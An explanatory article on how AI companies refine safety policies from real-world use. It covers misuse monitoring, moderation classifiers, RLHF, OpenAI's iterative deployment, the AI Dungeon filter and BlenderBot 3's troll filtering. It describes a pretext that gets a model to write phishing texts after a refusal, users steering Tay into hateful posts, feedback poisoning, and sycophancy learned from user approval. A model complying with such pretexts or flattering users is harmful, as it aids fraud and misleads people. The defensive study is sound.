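# Learning from real-world use to refine language-model safety policies

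## How companies learn from the use of their language models

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to answer text with text. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test their models before release. Millions of people then find uses for them that no tester thought of, and some of those uses do harm. The companies watch for this and revise their rules, training methods and controls in response. In iterative deployment, the deliberate form of this practice, a company releases a model in steps and uses what it sees at each step to change the model, its rules or its safeguards before the next. Safeguards are measures that prevent, detect or limit harm. Some work inside the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, and others work outside it, such as closing a user's account.

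The deployer is the company that offers a model to users or developers and sets the rules for its use. It usually offers the model through a chat product or an API (application programming interface). In a chat product such as ChatGPT, people write to the model on the deployer's own site or app, and the deployer holds both the account and the conversation. Through an API, another company's software sends text to the model and receives the answer, so a school or bank can build the model into its own product. OpenAI opened its API to developers and researchers in June 2020, and found over the next two years that misuse often differed from the kinds it had feared most.

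How much a deployer can see depends on how people reach the model. An API customer may have thousands of users whom the deployer cannot tell apart. Anthropic lets API customers choose whether to pass on a scrambled identifier for each user, and advises them to warn, slow down or suspend people who repeatedly break the rules. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, has employees check the content that its automated systems flag, unless it has approved the customer for "modified abuse monitoring". If a model's developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run it on their own computers, and the developer cannot see what they do with it.

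### What a deployer can change

Two sets of written rules apply to a deployed model. The usage policy covers what users and developers may do with it. As of November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbade "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing, employment and credit without human review. Behaviour rules cover how the model should respond; OpenAI publishes these as the Model Spec. A person can break the usage policy while the model follows its behaviour rules, for instance by asking for an ordinary business letter and then using it in a fraud.

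A written rule changes little until the deployer builds it into the system, for example through training. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's Safeguards team takes harmful outputs to the employees who fine-tune the model, or train it further for particular behaviour. They can change the training, or they can change the system prompt, which requires no retraining. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words.

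Companies also enforce their policies with classifiers, models that score text for a given kind of content or behaviour and flag it above a threshold. Anthropic runs several at once during a conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer altogether. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier for unwanted content. OpenAI defined a taxonomy of that content, wrote instructions for the people who label examples, and checked the quality of their labels. To catch rare events, it used active learning, a method of choosing which new examples people should label next. When a usage policy changes, the company therefore has to update the taxonomy and the labelling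 instructions before such a classifier can enforce the change.

Account enforcement acts on the user rather than the text. According to *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, OpenAI's measures range from warnings to loss of access, and the choice depends on legal requirements, the severity of the violation and whether the user has committed others.

Finally, companies can learn from pre-release evaluations, which test a model before users get it. Anthropic tests how its models respond to clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. It uses its own models to grade the answers, with human review as a check. While evaluating a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the company concluded that the tool could increase spam production. Before launch, it added new detection methods and the option of switching the tool off for suspect accounts. More than 70 outside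 experts helped test GPT-4o, and OpenAI (2024) turned weaknesses in earlier versions of the model into evaluations for later ones.

### The cycle of observation and revision

Misuse monitoring is the automated and human review of use to find violations of the usage policy. It is the first half of a cycle, which an invented case can illustrate. A man asks a chat product to write a text message in the name of a parcel company, telling the recipient to pay a small redelivery fee through a link. The model refuses. He says that he teaches office staff to recognise fraud and needs forty realistic examples. The model writes them, and he sends them to strangers.

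The deployer begins by collecting signals. Automated systems score the messages, other people send in reports, and users give feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, complaints, and choices between two answers. Anthropic also follows hacker forums and industry reporting and compares its findings with its own records. The strangers who receive the parcel messages are a poor source because they do not know a language model wrote them.

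Each of the man's forty parcel notices looks harmless on its own, so each scores below the classifier's threshold. These are false negatives, harmful uses that the system misses. The pattern across the notices reveals the misuse. For such cases, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization, in which a system summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole.

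Lowering the threshold would have caught the messages individually, but it would also have produced more false positives, which are harmless uses that the system flags. The share of flags that are mistaken depends on prevalence, the share of all users or conversations in which a given kind of use occurs. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves a scam, and that a classifier catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Among a million conversations, it will flag 95 of the 100 scams and 9,999 harmless conversations. Although the classifier sounds accurate, more than 99% of its flags are mistaken.

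People review flags before serious consequences follow. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the procedure for signs of violence. Trained reviewers read the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and they can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or ban the user. If a case points to an imminent and credible danger to others, the company may report the user to law enforcement. When its tools detect a problem in ChatGPT, OpenAI typically just warns the user or blocks the answer, and it bans accounts only for egregious behaviour. It counts automated spam and phishing as violations and describes a warning as a chance to stop before restrictions follow. Users can appeal, and OpenAI says it will reverse its action if the appeal succeeds. The company's two accounts of the process omit the share of flags that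 reviewers dismiss and the share of appeals that succeed, so outsiders cannot work out from them how often the system is wrong.

The reviewer in the invented case sees the refused request, then the pretext, and closes the account. This stops one man, but someone else can use the same pretext, so employees have to diagnose why the model complied. The usage policy already forbids scams and needs no change. The behaviour rules allow help with security training but don't distinguish between explaining the signs of a fraudulent message and supplying forty that are ready to send. The classifier also checked each message separately. The employees write a narrower rule that requires training examples to have a visible label and no working link, and they retrain the classifier on whole conversations. A model can help with this stage too. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it used GPT-4 in developing content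 policy and making moderation decisions, and that this made policy refinement faster.

Before releasing the changes, the deployer needs to test the revised system on old scams, including this one, and on requests from people who really do train office staff. If the system refuses those people, the changes have replaced one kind of error with another. After testing, the deployer releases the changes, perhaps to a small share of users first, and monitors their use again.

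Follow-up monitoring can be hard to interpret. If flags for parcel scams fall by half, there may be fewer scams, or scammers may have found wording that the classifier misses. To tell which, employees could read a random sample of unflagged conversations. But if one conversation in 10,000 is a scam, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about one, even if the classifier missed every scam.

### Learning by people and learning by the model

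In the cycle above, people read the evidence, judge that something went wrong and write a rule. A deployer can also shape the model directly by turning user feedback into a reward signal, a score that determines which answers training makes more likely.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the standard form, the developer fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead for A means about an 88% chance that the person prefers A. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language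 model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The people who compare answers are often paid raters who follow written instructions, but ordinary users, who have no such instructions, can do it instead.

Companies have long used both kinds of learning. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) describes policies that grew more nuanced as the company saw real use, and also describes improving ChatGPT by further training on people's conversations. Answers that users had flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for making GPT-4 more accurate. The two kinds differ in who decides what counts as a better answer, but a single change can combine them. When Anthropic's employees find harmful outputs and respond by updating the reward model, people still decide what the model should learn, and training only applies their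 decision.

In the parcel scam, the man clicks thumbs-up after the model writes his forty messages. A reviewer who reads the conversation records a violation, but a training process that uses the rating without review counts the conversation as a success. The man isn't trying to influence training, but other users may deliberately give misleading feedback to make a model trained on it worse, which is called feedback poisoning. Honest feedback can also mislead training because people tend to like agreement. A model that learns from their approval may become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to please or agree with users at the expense of the truth or their interests.

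### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI's fullest case for learning from use is in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. The argument depends on how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks, will arrive. OpenAI had once pictured a sudden moment when AI would go from toy problems to changing the world. In that case, a company could learn little about the decisive system from today's systems, and could at best rehearse by treating weak systems with more caution than their abilities call for. By 2025 OpenAI instead saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system resembles the one before it, experience with the present model is the best available guide to the next. Release also gives society time to adapt and brings people the benefits sooner,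 so OpenAI concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI's example of the older attitude was GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that it announced in February 2019 but at first withheld, publishing only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misuses that OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. In May the company adopted what it called staged release, which meant releasing a family of models gradually and assessing the effects after each stage. It published a 345-million-parameter version and gave the larger ones to selected partners. It released the full model nine months after announcing it.

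Miles Brundage, who worked on that release and later headed policy research at OpenAI, rejected the contrast. He said that the company had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, and that its caution was not based on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The documents from 2019 support his account. Staged release is very close to iterative deployment, and the reasons OpenAI gave at the time concerned fake and abusive text. OpenAI also had a practical reason to go slowly, whether AGI would arrive suddenly or gradually, because it was publishing weights that it could not take back.

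In its 2025 argument, OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and said that if risks became unacceptable it might confine a model to controlled settings or trusted users, or release only tools that the model had developed. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the method works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, which may not describe OpenAI's approach. By 30 November 2026 OpenAI's emphasis had moved further towards restraint. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and saw reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

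Learning from deployment works only if the company can see any resulting harm, someone can reverse or contain that harm, and the company can measure the effects of its changes.

GPT-2 was an early sign that a company may not see how its model is misused. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. Since anyone could run the published versions in private, the lack of evidence was weak grounds for thinking that nobody had done so, and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. A chat product leaves a far better record, but only of conversations, so it would not show the loss in the parcel scam, which happens on a stranger's phone.

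A deployer can reverse some of its decisions, such as closing an account by mistake or releasing a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot give the scammer's victims their money back. OpenAI describes a range of possible failures that extends to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". A company would have to learn about harms this severe before wide release, while only a few people use the model and the company watches closely. OpenAI has done this at least once. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts how limited internal use of a model exposed failures that OpenAI's evaluations had missed.

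Measurement may be the hardest of the three. In 2023 OpenAI stated that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. That is a large improvement in the model's answers, but the figure does not measure how many harmless requests GPT-4 also refused or whether fewer people were harmed. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that safety is often harder to measure, and therefore to optimise, than a skill such as solving mathematical problems.

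## The GPT-3 API: misuse that had not been predicted

By the time OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, it had spent more than a year studying how people might misuse GPT-2. Much of that work concerned influence operations, which are organised, deceptive campaigns to sway public opinion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) described advanced persistent threats, skilled and well-funded groups that often work for governments, as the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse the model. These groups were also hard to observe. On public forums, OpenAI's staff found only talk of misuse and a few openly stated plans.

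The new API ran on GPT-3, a much larger model. The paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), listed a broad range of possible misuses, including misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent essays and abuse of legal processes. Many of these need people who can write well enough, and a good model would remove that need. GPT-3 could already produce several paragraphs that readers found hard to tell from human writing, which the paper called a "concerning milestone".

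In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) said it would cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It began with a private beta and reviewed each application before the developer could launch it. Reviewers asked who the end users were, how open-ended the application was and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. Limits on the length of inputs and outputs counted in an application's favour.

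Codex, a model for writing computer code, followed a year later and raised concerns about malware. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) predicted that attackers might soon want to use such models for malware and phishing, but early tests were mostly reassuring. Codex was worse than rudimentary existing tools at finding security flaws and no better than ordinary language models at writing phishing messages.

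### What OpenAI reported in 2022

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) described the first two years of the API. The company had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than influence operations. Some of these uses, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, had not featured prominently in its risk assessments. OpenAI had built its guidelines and detection systems around the dangers it expected, including misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, and had to adapt them to how people actually misused the models.

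Spam was on both of the 2020 lists, so the surprise was partly about how common the misuse was. OpenAI distinguished misuse it had not anticipated from misuse it had anticipated but not expected to be so prevalent. It did not say which examples belonged to which category.

It also published no rates. "Hundreds of actors" could be a large or a tiny share of the API's customers, and OpenAI did not say how many of them were spammers, how many were running influence operations or how many people it had stopped by mistake. Readers therefore can't tell how far the forecast missed. Spammers usually send a lot of similar text, which makes them easy to notice, while the groups that OpenAI worried about in 2019 take care to hide. Its reviewers were also turning away risky applications before they went live, so influence operations may have been scarce on the API because OpenAI had prepared for them.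 (Anthropic later built a tool, Clio, that can look for misuse nobody has thought to search for.)

OpenAI believed that its approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one, but there was no hands-off API to compare it with. The company could have partly tested this belief by introducing a new control for some customers before others and comparing violations between the two groups. It reported no such comparison.

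OpenAI said that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Three months later it issued *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) jointly with Cohere and AI21 Labs, which also sold access to language models. The statement asked providers to prohibit uses such as spam and fraud, build systems to enforce the ban, and publicly disclose what they learned about safety and misuse. It did not specify any figures to disclose. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Percy Liang of Stanford provided statements of support. Liang wanted more voices from outside industry and argued that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

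### The cap on output length

A footnote in OpenAI's 2022 account describes the clearest case of the company dropping an assumption after seeing real use. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand. OpenAI expected that a model could do this work for them, so it set maximum lengths for the text GPT-3 could generate.

The cap also hindered legitimate customers who wanted long texts. OpenAI ran a pilot study with a few customers to test whether it could safely allow long-form generation, and concluded that the output restrictions had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to believe that the greater risk could be short text that amplifies misleading content or increases engagement with it.

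This makes sense because a cap limits the length of each answer but not the number of answers. Someone who wants five hundred admiring comments under a false article needs only a sentence or two for each, and an advertisement for a miracle pill can be just as short.

Still, the published evidence is limited. OpenAI did not report how many customers were in the pilot or how many violations occurred with and without the cap. Customers whom a company picks for a pilot are also likely to be better behaved than average, so their conduct is weak evidence of what a spammer would do with longer outputs. The new view about short text was also a forecast, and a pilot on long text could not confirm it.

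As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* guide for developers still advised that limiting output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) helps reduce the chance of misuse. This can be good advice for a narrow application. A shop's delivery assistant, for example, rarely needs more than a few sentences, and a cap makes it less useful for anything else. But the guide gives no evidence and does not mention the earlier finding.

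### Poor benchmarks and missing policies

OpenAI had also tried to measure risk with academic benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), but found that they often did not resemble the misuse it saw. Some were too narrow, for example measuring only gender bias about occupations, while others grouped very different problems as "toxicity". Some tested the model with multiple-choice questions, although customers used it to write. Benchmarks could also omit content that OpenAI had found to be correlated with misuse, such as erotic text. OpenAI then developed its own tests and classifiers. Measuring the effects on society was harder still, and OpenAI said that its internal studies had often "raised more questions than answers".

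OpenAI also admitted that it had taken longer to address some instances of misuse where it had no clear policy. It did not name them, but the game AI Dungeon may have been one.

### The AI Dungeon filter

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game made by a small company called Latitude. The player types what a character does, and a language model, then GPT-3, writes what happens next. In early 2021, some players were producing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude noticed the published stories and raised the matter with OpenAI, which then changed its content policy to prohibit such material. Techdirt's *Game Developer Deals With Sexual Content Generated By Users*, drawing on a report in *Wired*, gives a different account, in which a new monitoring system detected the stories and OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately.

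Latitude agreed with the prohibition but had little time to enforce it. Latitude said it could either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which would have blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. It chose to build its own, and Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* dates the first test to 26 April. Latitude did not tell players in advance.

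The filter made obvious mistakes. VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported that the filter flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player used a swear word. The same player could not write a scene in which a mother hugged her children goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of material the filter should have caught but missed. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, acknowledged that the flags described to VICE were errors.

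The first version of the filter also banned players automatically, and Latitude later admitted that some of those bans were wrong. Part of the problem was that the model could produce forbidden material on its own, so some players were banned for content they had not written. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on data that contained unsafe text. After removing that text and retraining, the company found that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data too.

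Players complained at least as strongly about privacy. To stay within OpenAI's policy, Latitude had employees read flagged stories, and if a flag looked correct, they might read the player's other stories too. Players had treated these stories as private. A security researcher who had found a way into the game's data estimated that about half of the stories were sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work. One player, who had written on Reddit about using the game to deal with their own experience of child sexual assault, told VICE that it was a therapeutic tool.

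On 27 May 2021, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from the stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor at Taskup, a firm that OpenAI's data-labelling vendor was using. The contractor's job was to label text so that OpenAI could better identify sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission, and stopped sending samples to the vendor after the leak. In their 2022 paper, Markov and colleagues wrote that OpenAI obtained consent from all customers whose data it used to train its moderation models. The paper appeared more than a year after the leak, so the two statements may describe different periods.

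In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading players' stories and agreed on a new arrangement with OpenAI. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game now sent it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking it, and only Latitude's content rules applied there. Latitude expected fewer mistaken flags but slower responses for the players it diverted. The change also complicates any count of violations, because flagged requests would have stopped reaching OpenAI's models even if players kept writing the same stories.

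Latitude has since changed its main model provider. AI Dungeon now generates several continuations for each input, so that if one fails the filter, the player can receive another. Latitude says it never moderates unpublished content.

### Training a classifier on real traffic

OpenAI's technical response was a moderation classifier that Markov and colleagues built. It gives each text eight scores. Five are for sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment, and three are for severe forms of these: sexual content involving minors, hateful content that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. The taxonomy also describes acceptable content, such as sex education or a hateful remark that someone quotes to comment on it.

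The classifier covered only part of the misuse that OpenAI had reported, because racist role-play fits its categories but spam for medical products and misleading political content do not.

Harmful text was rare in the API's traffic. When OpenAI labelled random samples, 3.4% fell into at least one unwanted category and 0.03% contained hateful threats. These figures are the closest thing to a published incident rate, but they are shares of text samples, and a single busy customer could have produced many of the harmful ones.

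To find useful training examples, OpenAI drew a large random sample of traffic, masked possible personal information and scored each text with its latest classifier. It then used three methods to choose texts for people to label. It picked some at random so that part of the data reflected ordinary traffic, some because they scored above a threshold, and some because they scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. To make the selection more diverse, it weighted each group of samples by the square root of its size, so a group a hundred times larger than another had only ten times the weight. After people had labelled the selected texts, OpenAI retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

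Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random selection. Both versions began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and went through three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 production samples and chose about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the texts selected by active learning were unwanted in some way, against 3.4% under random selection. The share of hateful threats rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, or from less than one example to about thirteen in a batch of 2,000. The classifier trained on the actively selected texts improved more in every category.

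OpenAI needed to check the labels, and the rate at which labellers and auditors agreed was a poor measure of label quality. If 999 texts in 1,000 are harmless, a labeller who marks everything as harmless will agree with the auditor 99.9% of the time. For each category, OpenAI instead audited ten texts that labellers had marked as unwanted and ten that the classifier rated as probably unwanted.

In a separate experiment, OpenAI measured what production data added. It trained one classifier on about 90,000 public examples, a second with 69,000 synthetic examples added, and a third with another 60,000 labelled examples from production. It then tested all three on production traffic. The scores below combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of unwanted texts that the classifier catches) across all possible thresholds. A perfect score is 1.

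| Category | Public data | With synthetic examples | With production examples as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

Examples from production traffic greatly improved the classifier, above all at detecting self-harm content, which it could barely do without them. This is good evidence that a deployer can learn things from traffic that it can't learn from public datasets, but outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI withheld the production data for privacy and legal reasons. On public data, OpenAI's classifier and Perspective API, an established tool for moderating online comments, each tended to do best when the labels followed definitions close to its own. OpenAI's classifier did better on text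 labelled with OpenAI's categories, while Perspective did better on most of a well-known set of toxic comments.

The classifier also picked up false associations. An early version rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Of 21 training examples that contained "all immigrants", 17 were hateful, and the classifier learned to associate the phrase itself with hate. OpenAI's researchers wrote templates that attached the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as a "black blanket", so that neither the insult nor the group's name alone would predict the label. The templates raised the figure for hateful content in the table from 0.417 to 0.551 and reduced the bias, but did not remove it. Only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English, and OpenAI had not rigorously tested the classifier in those languages.

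Anyone can send text to a commercial moderation service and see how it responds, so outside researchers can check for such errors without the company's data. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) found that OpenAI's service performed best on one dataset among the services tested. All the services tended to flag too much speech about people of colour and LGBTQ+ people, and all struggled to detect implicit hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five widely used services and found that they relied heavily on the names of groups, which likely caused these errors. They missed hateful messages that used coded language and flagged harmless ones that named a group, including replies that argued against hate. OpenAI's researchers had found the same kinds of error in their own classifier in 2022.

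### Rules that a model reads at run time

A trained classifier learns a policy only through labelled examples, so a new rule requires new labels and retraining. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models with public weights that take a written policy and the text to be judged, reason about how the policy applies, and return a verdict. A developer can change a rule by editing the policy.

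OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. OpenAI often launches a new model under relatively strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in real use. Safety Reasoner lets it do this faster than it could by retraining a classifier. However, in some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

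The published results are in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the internal test, a model applied several policies to each text and scored a point only if it got all of them right. The other columns give F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on the public dataset from the 2022 classifier paper and on ToxicChat, a set of users' messages to a chatbot.

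| Model | All policies correct | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The special training clearly helped, since both safeguard models beat the gpt-oss models they came from on all three tests. The model could have scored 46.3% even if it judged most individual policies correctly. For example, if there were five policies per text and the errors were independent, a model that judged each policy correctly 86% of the time would get about the same score. OpenAI did not publish the number of policies, so readers cannot work out the error rate for each.

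OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the new models are too slow and expensive to run on everything on a large platform. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses a small, fast classifier to pick out potentially relevant text, which Safety Reasoner then examines more closely.

Outside tests suggest that models still have trouble following a policy they have just been given. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 conversations, each with policies of about 20 rules, and asked them to name every rule that the conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, found exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, and in 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others. Rewriting the policies around invented concepts,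 so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge about safety, lowered the figure to 12.9%. Real policies are full of exceptions, and a company that has just discovered a new kind of misuse may well need concepts that are new to the model.

*LPG* (2026) tested more directly whether editing a policy changes the verdict. The researchers took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the right answer changed from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, built specifically to enforce written policies, did so in only 36% and kept enforcing the deleted rule in the rest. The improvement with reasoning gives some support to OpenAI's design, but a company that revises a policy this way would still need to test whether the model's verdicts have changed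 too.

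## BlenderBot 3: learning from users who may be hostile

In March 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter and expected it to get better at conversation by talking to people. Within a day users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack. Some users had simply told Tay to repeat what they wrote, which requires no learning, so the case is weaker evidence about training on hostile users than is often assumed. Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce did not have the same trouble. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) cite the two chatbots as a sign that hostile behaviour varies from one deployment to another.

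### What BlenderBot 3 collected

Six years later, on 5 August 2022, Meta deliberately took on the problem by opening BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States on a public website. The bot could search the internet and store what it learned about a user during the conversation. Meta wanted the public's conversations as training data. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that paid workers, by contrast, follow a researcher's instructions and may not talk about what ordinary users care about.

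Meta planned to collect BlenderBot 3's conversations, train a new version on them in one large batch, and then release that version, rather than have the bot learn while it was talking. Users could click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each of the bot's messages. After a thumbs-down, the site asked whether the message was off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or bad in some other way. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Users who didn't want to share a conversation could untick a box.

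Meta also used a safety classifier and a list of keywords to check users' messages and the bot's replies. If either looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject.

Before the launch, Meta had compared several kinds of feedback in conversations with paid workers. A smaller, older version, BlenderBot 2, gave good responses 33.2% of the time. Training it on simple good-or-bad ratings raised this to 37.8% with the better of two methods. A thumbs-down takes the user one click but doesn't show the developer what went wrong. Training on corrections to the specific step that failed, such as a poor search query, raised the rate to 42.0%, and combining both kinds of feedback raised it to 47.0%.

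### SafetyMix: helpers and trolls

These workers had reason to answer honestly, but the public might not. Ju and colleagues therefore built SafetyMix, a benchmark for learning from a mixture of honest users ("helpers") and hostile or careless ones ("trolls"). The task was to train a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones when some users had mislabelled training examples.

The messages came from an existing collection of 30,000 written by paid workers. For half of them, the workers had tried to write messages that were hard to classify, such as an insult without swear words. About 10% of the collection was unsafe. The researchers assigned about ten messages to each simulated user and changed the labels to imitate different kinds of troll. Each experiment used only 200 training messages, which made the task hard enough to show differences between methods. The test set had 900 safe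 and 100 unsafe messages, all correctly labeled. The score weighted the two classes equally, so guessing would produce a 50% error rate.

The classifier's error rate was 4% when all users were honest, and rose to 31% when half of them were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

Ju and colleagues then tried to remove the bad labels automatically. They split the training data into parts and, for each part, trained a model on the others and had it predict the labels. This gave them a prediction for each message to compare with the user's label. One filter removes each message where the two disagree, and another removes all of a user's messages if that user's labels disagree with the predictions too often.

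The best method combined the two rules by removing the worst users completely and then removing suspicious messages from everyone else. Against the ordinary trolls, removing single messages alone reduced the error rate from 31% to 19%, while removing whole users alone reduced it only to 23%, partly because even these trolls labelled some messages correctly. The table gives the classifier's error rates after training. Half of the users were trolls in every row except the first, and the last column shows the error rates if the researchers could remove every false label.

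| Users in the training data | No filter | Single messages | Users and messages | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Trolls who reverse most labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| The same, with difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Trolls who mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Trolls who mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy users who often label at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
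| Trolls who send only difficult unsafe messages and mark them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

When no users were hostile, the filters raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%. But they failed against the trolls in the last row, whom Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls. Without a filter, these users raised the error rate to 21%, and most of the filters raised it further. A filter can only catch a false label if the correct one can be learned from the rest of the data. Here, the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of the difficult unsafe messages, so the model had little basis for detecting the trolls' false labels.

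The filter that removed whole users deleted 63% of the gaslight trolls' false examples and no honest ones, yet the resulting classifier had an error rate of 38%, the highest in the experiment. Ju and colleagues did not explain this result. They thought gaslight trolls were realistic and left the problem to later research.

They also tried a softer way of using a person's record. It gives each message x a trust score:

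score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(the user's other messages)

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to the label the user gave, g is the average of f over the user's other messages, and α sets the weight given to f relative to g. If a label is fairly plausible, with f = 0.6, but the user's other labels average only 0.2, then with α = 0.5 the score is 0.4, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove it. The same label from a user with an average of 0.9 would score 0.75 and stay.

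Ju and colleagues tested this method on real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Paid workers labelled 527 messages from 81 conversations, with three workers per message, and the researchers measured how well two filters found the bad ones. The filter that used a person's other messages did better than the one that judged each message alone, which supports the idea that trolls tend to be repeat offenders. However, the workers judged whether people's messages were good responses, and the data contained no ratings from the users themselves. The test therefore showed that a user's record helps to find rude or unhelpful messages in real use, but not that it helps to find dishonest feedback.

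### What the public conversations contained

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, an admittedly arbitrary threshold. About 26% of the conversations were adversarial. Paid workers rated 46% of people's messages as good in these conversations, compared with 75% in the others.

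The share of hostile users depended partly on publicity. Before the launch, Meta brought in a small group of people through advertisements, and they were much less hostile. After news coverage and social media posts, many users came to the chatbot to discuss divisive politics or Meta and its chief executive.

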